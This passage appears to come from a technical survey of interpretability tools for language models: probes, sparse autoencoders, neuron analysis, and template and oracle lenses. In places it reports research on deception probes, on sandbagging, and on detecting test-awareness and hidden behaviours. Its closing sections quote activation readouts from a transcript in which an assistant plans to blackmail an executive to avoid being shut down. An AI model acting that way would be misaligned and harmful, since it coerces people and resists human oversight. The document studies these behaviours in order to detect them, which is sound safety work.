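If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, most of its accuracy may come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the activations may still encode the property even if a probe scores low.

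The control can give a misleading result when the language model itself can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it the least selective in the comparison by this measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Random labels should also let a probe use the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position.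 The probes were compared by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels scored about 0.28 higher on average than those trained on the shuffled labels. The gap in Qwen 2.5 7B was about 0.26, so the probes use information besides position.

However, control labels would not have caught the money problem. A probe that detects the topic does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it looks selective. Exposing it requires changing the wording while keeping the concept, or comparing the probe with a classifier that gets only the text. Tsatsos made the second comparison on four base models. On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to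 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they had partly learned to detect harmful-sounding wording. Tsatsos also cites a less favourable result by Wang and colleagues (2026), whose probes for malicious requests did no better than word counts.

Testing in a new setting is the stricter check, but a new dataset usually changes several things at once. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured these changes separately for probes that detect false medical statements in four open models. A different writing style lowered AUROC by about 0.10, and a different medical specialty lowered it by about 0.03. Moving to another question collection lowered it by 0.12 in one case and 0.21 in the other, and the question format did not explain the loss. The probes had picked up something about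 how people had assembled the datasets. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes for language proficiency, whose performance fell by 37.9% outside the training distribution, apparently because they had picked up language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, found that probes also perform poorly on long texts and conversations of several turns.

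A probe can fail to transfer to a new setting even when the model's activations there contain information about the concept. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on other tasks. It reached 0.874 and 0.706 AUROC on two tasks about insider trading, but only 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained directly on these tasks reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations did contain the information.

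Yoo and Skapars then restricted the role-play probe to 8 to 15 of the main axes of variation in its training activations. They used labelled examples from the new task to pick the axes, but still fitted the weights on role-play. AUROC rose to about 0.93 on the harder insider-trading task and 0.83 on sandbagging, so role-play and the new task shared some direction that ordinary training had missed. Without labels from the new task, they had a language model pick axes whose descriptions sounded general, which recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. These results come from one model and one training set.

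Tsatsos applied each probe, unchanged, to two later models trained from the same base. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Investigators may not need to train a new probe for every release, at least within a model family.

### Unused information and mismatched labels

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect information the model doesn't use. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, where the activations for the seven weekdays form a rough circle in a plane. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", tested with 22 different hours, early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours shifted it towards the next. The shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. A probe limited to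 that plane could probably tell early hours from late ones better than chance.

The researchers then moved the activation around the circle, up to halfway to the next day, and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along the main early–late direction, which lies outside the plane, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The time could be read from both the circle and the early–late direction, but only the early–late direction affected the answer. More test data would not have revealed this difference.

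The researcher's label can also differ from the model's own category. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. They began with probes and made little progress. In hindsight, they were training the probes on quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current token's position and the line width. They made progress after looking at features from a learned dictionary, which suggested better variables: characters so far, line width and characters remaining.

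A mismatched label is harder to spot than a confounded topic because the probe may work moderately well everywhere. A good check is to train probes for several rival labels on the same activations and see which is most accurate in held-out settings. For "deception", the rival labels might be "saying something false", "hiding a motive" and "playing a part". If the probes for these three don't transfer to one another, "deception" was probably too broad a label.

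### Probes with the J-space part removed

Probes can also determine whether the model represents grammatical tense, a case where *past* was missing from the lens readout. An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such an experiment, run mainly to test whether telling the model to imagine a property changes only the J-space or the rest of the activation too.

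The researchers used 24 stimuli for each of four properties: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The starting text was, for example, a JavaScript snippet, a present-tense sentence, a noun or a lowercase word. In one condition, they gave the model this text and told it to imagine that the text was Python, in the past tense, a verb or in capitals. In another, they gave it a matched text that really had that property.

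For each property, they computed a difference-of-means probe from real examples with and without it. They then projected out the probe's J-space part, using 25 J-lens directions. Across the middle layers, they compared the remaining probe's reading with the J-lens activation of the tokens that name the property, such as *python* or *past*. They expressed both in standard deviations from a baseline without the instruction.

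The instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations, but the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of the baseline for every property. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. Past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by about six, but *past* stayed far down the lens ranking. The lens can therefore give both false positives and false negatives about a text's properties.

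The researchers made the probe from the contrast between real examples, so it should respond to real examples. The strong signal that remained after they removed the J-space component is more informative. The probe's lack of response to the instruction is weaker evidence, because the instruction leaves the text itself unchanged. A probe that responded only to *-ed* endings or Python's keywords would not have responded to the instruction either. The experiment shows that information about the text exists outside the J-space, but not how abstract that information is. For tense, one could test this with verbs whose form doesn't change, as in "Yesterday they put the chairs away" and "Every day they put the chairs away".

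### When the concept is a curve

All of these probes assume that a concept lies along a single direction, but some concepts don't. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe after layer 1 still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it explains 98.5% of the variation. It fits this well because the position along the probe's direction rises with the count, but it doesn't show the curve's bends.

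They also trained a classifier with one output for each of the 150 counts. Its typical error was 5 characters, and each output responded to a range of neighbouring counts. Outside that range, the response dipped and then rose again slightly, because many values were packed into few dimensions. Six dimensions captured 82% of the variance in the classifier's 150 weight vectors. Examining many probes together can therefore reveal a shape that would not be visible from a single probe.

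The bends let neighbouring counts stay distinct while their activations have similar lengths. On a straight line, 41 and 42 would have to be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, and 150 steps of that size would make some activations very large. The curve also lets the model compare counts by rotation. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count onto the curve for the line width, with a small offset, so that the two match just before the line is full. Replacing the six-dimensional part with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses the count, even though no number words appear in the J-lens readout when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues such text.

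A linear probe does much worse on a closed circle. If the seven weekdays are spaced equally, 51.4° apart, a probe pointed at Wednesday outputs 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for both Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for Saturday and Sunday. It detects Wednesday perfectly but does not distinguish Tuesday from Thursday. A linear regression that predicts each day's number, from 1 to 7, using both coordinates has an R² of only 0.66 and gives Sunday a lower value (5.0) than Friday (5.8). A researcher might conclude that the model barely represents the order of the days, although the circle encodes it exactly.

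Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this for days and months. They count a representation as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Their probe for the circle predicts two numbers at once:

*P h* ≈ (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

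Here α is the number of the day, and *h* is the activation projected onto the five directions along which activations vary most. Each output comes from an ordinary linear probe, and the outputs together give the angle.

The researchers then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Of 49 questions, Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers set the angle on the circle to a different day and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model that has the circle can't necessarily use it to calculate.

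### Between the points

A circle drawn through the activations for the seven days of the week suggests that the points between them also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found little meaning between the days. When they moved the activation around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Activations for sentences that could refer to either of two days stayed near one day's angle and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. In ordinary web text, the context shifted all seven days together, and seven clusters remained after the researchers subtracted that shift.

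Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) had seen smooth changes around the same circle in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. According to Gupta and colleagues, the results differ because Wurgaft's team intervened near the output, where a change in the activation translates almost directly into token scores. Weekdays are also discrete, whereas colours and temperatures are continuous. For these continuous concepts, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that moving along the curve changed the model's descriptions smoothly.

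Curvature also affects steering a model along a probe's direction. On the weekday circle, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, far from any real day. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect in a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line towards a higher average made the predicted spread too wide along the way, while following the curved path kept it about right.

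Another approach is to describe the region that a concept occupies. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits a cone around the average direction of a concept's examples and limits the length of the activations. Across many models and concepts, these regions contained 94% of new examples of the concept, but they also contained many examples of other things. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, 79% of the examples inside the region had the concept when it was a group of related tokens. For meanings labelled by people, only 57% did, barely better than chance. A probe could separate these better because it also learns from negative examples, but the result is a reason not to assume that a human category has a neat region of its own.

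For a concept that comes in degrees, such as suspicion, an investigator can check whether the model represents it along a curve by computing the difference of means separately for each step up the scale. If the representation is a straight line, all the steps point the same way. Steps along a curve change direction; on the weekday circle, for example, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point 154° apart.

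## Searching for unnamed concepts with sparse dictionaries and neurons

A probe can find only a concept that a researcher already has in mind, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations. Researchers then try to work out what each entry, or feature, represents. Because training an SAE doesn't involve the vocabulary, a feature can in principle match a concept that has no token.

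### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(W_e *h* + b_e)

*ĥ* = W_d *f* + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction *d_i* of one feature, so *ĥ* is a constant plus a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise this loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

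L = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖*d_i*‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that grows with the strengths of the active features, so training favours solutions that use few of them. λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor ‖*d_i*‖, training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the *k* strongest features for each activation.

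If only a few of a model's concepts are active at once, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, a dictionary with one feature per concept can reconstruct the activations with few active features. Researchers therefore expect features to match concepts. But the loss measures only accuracy and sparsity, and a dictionary that divides the concepts differently can sometimes have a lower loss.

### From a dictionary to a candidate concept

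A trained dictionary produces far more feature activations than an investigator can read. According to Anthropic, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, and many features are "boring" ones that track syntax or the particular tokens that express a decision. Investigators usually shorten the list by comparing texts where the model does something puzzling with similar texts where it doesn't, then looking at the features whose average activation differs most. Anthropic used contrastive prompts this way to study Claude Opus 4.6. It has also experimented with averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation, so that the SAE describes each turn once instead of describing every token.

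Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied the full procedure to three small chat models. They had noticed that such models use a narrow vocabulary when asked open-ended questions like "what fascinates you?" They sampled 4,000 answers from Qwen3-1.7B, half to such questions and half to practical requests such as recipes. They chose eight nouns for mental or philosophical categories that were common in answers to the open-ended questions and almost absent from the others. Then they ran an SAE with about 32,000 features on every answer, averaged each feature's activation over the answer, and ranked the features by how much more active they were in answers that used these nouns. They shuffled the answers between groups 200 times to see how large a difference chance could produce. The top feature activated most on text about the philosophy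 of mind. When they suppressed the top feature in each model, the typical vocabulary fell to between 9% and 40% of its normal rate.

Researchers can run this search without a name for the concept, but they need a hunch about which texts to compare. For example, a feature that represents the suspicion of being tested won't reach the top of the list if it is equally active in both sets of texts.

### Labels from texts and labels from tokens

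Most labels come from a feature's inputs. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes a description. To check the description, another model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

A researcher can also label a feature by the tokens it promotes. To find them, the researcher treats the feature's direction *d_i* as an activation and applies a lens to it. With the J-lens, the token scores are W_U J_ℓ *d_i*. This method requires no texts and works well for a concept like "spider".

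The output method gives a misleading answer for a non-lexical feature rather than none, because some tokens always rank highest. If the scores of 100,000 tokens were random draws from a bell curve, the highest would typically be more than four standard deviations above the average. Someone who sees only the top tokens may then invent a theme that connects them. A list of unrelated words is better, because the reader can at least see that something is wrong.

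Input labels avoid this problem, but they describe only when a feature is active, which can differ from how it affects the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen review several studies that found this difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) derived descriptions from features' effects on the output and showed that input-based descriptions do not capture those effects. Arad and colleagues found that features with a high input score rarely also have a high output score. For individual neurons, Huang and colleagues found that even explanations with high confidence scores had little causal force.

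Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add a case in which strengthening a feature had the opposite effect from what its label suggested. The feature, found in Qwen3-1.7B, activated most on disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. The model normally gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity, but when the feature was strengthened to the highest setting, the disclaimers disappeared entirely. At half that strength, the model often took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. When the researchers steered the model against it, the model dropped the disclaimer and began to speak as a collective "we".

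It is unclear how common such features are. One other Qwen feature seemed to behave the same way, but its text was only degrading. A planned check of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other clean case, but it had little chance of finding one because Qwen's text had already degraded at the strengths where its style changed.

Labels for single features can also miss what several features do together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features, nearly at right angles to one another, labelled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimer, and wonder about the cosmos. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed, but suppressing all three left placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been, an effect the labels did not suggest. A strict detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers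 distorted the activations by the same amount along random directions.

A feature's effects depend on which later components read it, so the model's weights may show some of what the texts don't. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

### A census of features

To see how many features point towards tokens at all, one can measure how unevenly each feature's scores are spread over the vocabulary. A standard measure is kurtosis:

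K = average of ((s_t − s̄) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here s_t is the feature's score for token *t*, and s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all tokens. Because of the fourth power, K is large when a few tokens score far above the rest. It is zero when the scores follow a bell curve. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a feature that raises one token's score and leaves the others unchanged has a K of about 995. If it raises ten tokens equally, K is 95, and if it raises 200 equally, K is 0.25.

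High kurtosis seems to be a good sign that a direction has a clear meaning. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, found that neurons with a single coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis over the vocabulary. They used this to separate neuron weights into cleaner directions without running the model on any text. But a direction with a clear meaning need not have high kurtosis, and a search for high kurtosis will miss every concept that has no small set of matching tokens.

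*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes such a census of one million SAE features at one layer. A feature for limits scored 20.9. A feature for a loop variable, which a program uses to keep track of repeated steps, scored only 0.3, although programmers have words for it. Once the researchers excluded features that mainly drive the model's output, the share inside the J-space peaked at about 15%. Most of the low-scoring features looked like syntax and bookkeeping.

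The census shows that a feature without a matching token usually represents something ordinary. Abstract non-lexical concepts, such as a suspicion or a plan, may be rare, since models have to track grammar and position at every token, while representing a suspicion is useful much less often. But the census can't establish that they are rare, because dictionaries and labels could produce the same result by missing abstract concepts, and there are several reasons to think they do miss some.

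### What dictionaries and labels miss

The training loss gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose a concept has strength 2 but appears at only one token in a million. Leaving it out of the dictionary adds a squared error of 4 at that token, or an average of 0.000004 per token. Leaving out a grammatical property that has strength 1 at every tenth token adds an average of 0.1, 25,000 times as much. A dictionary of limited size will therefore contain a lot of grammar, however many abstract concepts the model has.

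The choice of training texts matters for the same reason. If an SAE is trained on ordinary web pages, its data may include almost no cases where a model works out that it is being tested. Two of the three SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used came from base models, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. Any concept that a model acquires during that later training would be missing from those two SAEs' dictionaries.

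An SAE can also miss weak concepts. If a concept has strength *a* along a unit direction that no other feature shares, the loss is lowest when the SAE records the strength as *a* − λ/2, or as zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 3 is recorded as 2.5, and a strength of 0.4 is recorded as zero.

General concepts are also prone to a problem called absorption. Let *p* be the direction for "this is a test" and *c* the direction for "these company emails are fictional", both of length 1 and at right angles, and suppose that *c* never occurs without *p*. When both are present, the activation is *p* + *c*. Two separate features would rebuild it at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along *p* + *c* would rebuild it just as well at a penalty of √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general "test" feature does not activate on fictional emails. An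 investigator who labels the general feature from the texts that activate it most strongly will see only tests, and has no reason to suspect that the feature misses some.

A larger dictionary may make things worse by splitting the concept. It might contain separate features for fictional emails, artificial coding tasks and trick questions, but none for the suspicion they have in common. Leask and colleagues, cited by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, found no set of basic features that stays the same across dictionary sizes. A count like the one in the census therefore depends on dictionary size, and splitting can inflate some categories more than others.

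Sparse dictionaries also fail to capture part of the activation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much this matters by replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. With the best SAEs of the time, the model usually predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Papers often reported the loss on a linear scale, which hid the size of this drop. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements take more computing power as the loss falls. In a reply, leogao added that the usual comparison, with a model whose activations have been set to zero, makes almost any SAE look good. The estimate is from 2024, and converting a loss into computing power is difficult, as Neel Nanda pointed out in the same discussion. Still, the missing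 part could contain much that matters, which is one reason to try methods that describe a whole activation in text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this approach as a response to tools whose outputs "don't speak for themselves".

A feature that represents a meaningful concept may still be given a trivial label. Models often hold a judgement about a passage at a line break or a full stop, as Qwen did when the lens returned the Chinese phrase for "what does this mean". If a feature represented such a judgement, the texts that activated it most strongly would all contain line breaks, and a hurried labeller could easily mistake it for a punctuation feature. Some of the census's bookkeeping features may be mislabelled in this way, though nobody knows how many.

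Abstract non-lexical concepts have therefore not been shown to be rare. A fair test would start with a concept known to be present. Researchers could train a model to have an unnamed concept, vary how often it appears in the SAE's training texts, and check whether the SAE learns a feature for it and whether a labeller who doesn't know the answer recognises the concept.

### The return to neurons

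Researchers turned to sparse dictionaries because a model's neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* called this "a serious roadblock" and offered learned features as a way past it. In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than they had seemed.

A neuron is one unit inside an MLP. It computes a number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector *w* to the residual stream. In most recent models, the activation is a product of two terms:

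activation = SiLU(*g · h*) × (*u · h*)

The vectors *g* and *u* are the neuron's input weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first term works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second term determines the sign, so the neuron can add either *w* or −*w*. Researchers call these its two poles and often interpret them separately.

The debate began in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the figures depend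 on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

In the essay, Cammarata also suggests that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. The superposition hypothesis instead holds that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts together. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If that pattern is common, a single neuron can come to represent a phrase with no token of its own and still respond to a fragment it detected earlier.

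Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this more formally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped its strong activations into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

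AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions were also good enough to simulate the neuron token by token where it was highly active. Substituting the simulated values for a removed neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is the most useful part of the work for studying unnamed concepts, because an agent can describe a neuron in a sentence whether or not the neuron's output resembles any token. The results apply mainly to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

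In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied the J-lens to neurons' output vectors to study what neurons contribute to the output. They estimated that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one neuron adds *John* both on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs have little in common, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron adds *John* at its negative pole, so someone who read only +*w* could also miss it.

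They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, and that the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent related concepts. The John neuron is good evidence for labeling neurons by their outputs, but its concept has a matching token. For a neuron that adds a suspicion or a grammatical property, the J-lens has the same weakness as it does for features.

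*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026), argues that the neurons are less sparse than Goodfire's headline figure suggests. The group measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Qwen3 family, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000. Goodfire had also left untouched one expert that is always active. Counting that expert, Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

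This shows that reading neurons one by one would not be enough to understand what a large model is doing at a given token. Someone would also have to work out how hundreds of thousands of contributions combine, a number that grows with the model's size. The result does not refute the claim that single neurons are readable, which the group plans to test separately.

Others doubt how far the results reach. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers want interpretability largely to anticipate bad behaviour in new situations, while a neuron's description comes from the texts someone happened to run through the model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research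 Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

A model can have both clean neurons and crowded activations. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compressing them everywhere would create too much interference and compression is needed more in the residual stream. If so, SAEs and neurons are suited to studying different parts of the model. What a single neuron adds may be clear, but an abstract concept that many neurons build up together exists as a unit only in the residual stream.

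Neurons come with the model, so an investigator can try them before training anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, their J-lens readouts and the texts that activated them most strongly, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given further training. Neuron descriptions are becoming easier to get, since Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a public collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

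## Translating activations into phrases and sentences

Lenses return single tokens, and a sparse autoencoder's features mean little to a reader until someone labels them. Other methods turn an activation directly into words, phrases or whole paragraphs. Methods with fewer constraints on their output can express more concepts, including ones like "this request is probably a test", but it is harder to tell whether their text reflects the activation or was made up by the model that generated it.

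### The template lens

The template lens gives a word its own direction even if the tokenizer splits the word. It comes from an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where Gurnee and colleagues built it for about 12,700 common words. For each word *w*, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to *w* and stop just before it. The passages varied in topic and style and never used *w* itself. The researchers then ran the model on the passages and averaged its activations at the last position, which gave a mean μ_w for each layer. The word's direction, or template, is:

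t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average for the other words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, called whitening, gives less weight to directions along which activations generally vary a lot. For example, suppose the activations before "photosynthesis" differ from the average by (2, 1), and activations in general have a variance of 16 along the first coordinate and 0.25 along the second. Ignoring λ, the template is (2/16, 1/0.25), or (0.125, 4). It relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, where the difference is two standard deviations, compared with half a standard deviation in the first.

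To read an activation, one takes its dot product with every template for that layer and ranks the words. The result should resemble a J-lens readout because of a rule called Stein's lemma. If activations *x* follow a Gaussian distribution and g(*x*) is the probability that the next word is *w*, then

E[∇g(*x*)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(*x*)(*x* − μ)]

The left side is the average effect of a small change to the activation on the chance that the model outputs *w*, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. The right side is the template, up to a constant factor. Real activations are not Gaussian, so this is only a rough justification.

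The J-lens returned the fragments *black* and *ext* on the emails in which an executive plans to shut the assistant down, and the template lens returned *blackmail*. Researchers can also use templates to replace one concept with another. When asked the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the model answered "Russian". It answered "German" after the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template. Swapping the J-lens directions for *tch* and *beeth* did not have this effect.

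Gurnee and colleagues also ran the template lens on the 126 prompts where the J-lens had done much worse on longer names. Averaging the J-lens's scores over a name's tokens did not help, but the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts, 53 with one-token names and 59 with longer ones, showed the same pattern. For one-token names, the template lens was slightly worse at readouts and somewhat better at swaps, but the order was reversed on another set of 50 such concepts, so the two lenses are probably about equal for one-token names.

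The template lens is fitted to predict what the model will say, so it has some of the tuned lens's faults. In early layers it sometimes shows the answer before the intermediate step. In the final layer, the word the model was about to say was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time, even when the lens had a template for it. A few irrelevant words also ranked high on many transcripts, and the researchers deleted them from the list.

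The larger limitation is that someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports an outside test of a template lens with 38,400 entries, using 2,400 prompts on each of five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The list contained only 25.7% of the concepts needed for the prompts. The right concept reached the top ten on about 22% of prompts, but on 67.5% to 80.8% when the researchers added it to the list. In swap tests, the new answer replaced the old one in the top ten in only 1.4% to 9.8% of trials, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's swap results. However, the prompts and models were different, and the paper was also promoting a rival method, so its template lens may not have been the best possible version.

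Concept Lens, the competing method, doesn't need a fixed list. It takes high-ranking J-lens tokens as possible first tokens and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt in context. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text, averages the activations over a neutral sentence that follows ("The capital of France is Paris"), and measures how well the resulting direction matches the original activation. Concept Lens put the right concept in the top ten on 36.6% of prompts, or 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that works better in early layers.

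In one example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to two logic puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The phrase "contradiction between the statements" ranked high only for that puzzle. Any competent reader of the puzzle could have proposed the phrase, so only its match with the activation is evidence about the model.

By the same paper's estimate, preparing a template lens takes 20 to 30 hours on an A100, a standard data-centre chip, and the passages cost an additional $1,500 to $2,000. Concept Lens needs about 0.1 A100-hours to calibrate on a 27-billion-parameter model that already has a J-lens.

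### The oracle lens

Listing every possible phrase in advance is hopeless, so Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to propose phrases. They first trained a reconstructor, a model that takes any phrase and outputs the template direction it should have. Ordinary templates served as its training data, and the new phrases came from Claude's own responses. With the reconstructor frozen, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, which receives an activation and writes a list of *K* phrases. If R(p_k) is the reconstructor's direction for the phrase p_k, the list should satisfy

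*h* ≈ c₁R(p₁) + c₂R(p₂) + … + c_K R(p_K), with every c_k ≥ 0

Here *h* is the whitened activation. The oracle gets a higher reward when its phrases can rebuild more of the activation. Because the coefficients can't be negative, a phrase can't increase the reward by pointing away from the activation.

The phrases explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Whitening makes every direction count equally, including those along which activations barely vary, so this measure is stricter than the share of raw variance. The researchers suggest that the method picks up only the part of the activation that the model could readily put into words.

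The blackmail transcript shows that phrases can convey more than single words. At an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off, the oracle limited to four-token phrases returned "blackmail him by revealing", "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". With 16 tokens per phrase, it returned near-complete sentences about using the executive's personal life to change his behaviour. Someone who saw only *black*, or even *blackmail*, would have had to guess who was threatening whom and with what. For a piece of faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug.

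At most positions, the phrases continue the text, but at line breaks, full stops and similar boundaries, they are often comments on the situation. At the timestamp of the email announcing the assistant's shutdown, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the model itself continued the text from these positions, it produced only ordinary next words, such as "2 hours ago". The oracle's training treats all positions alike, so the difference probably comes from the activations. The pattern also fits the earlier finding that Qwen's judgements about a text appear at punctuation.

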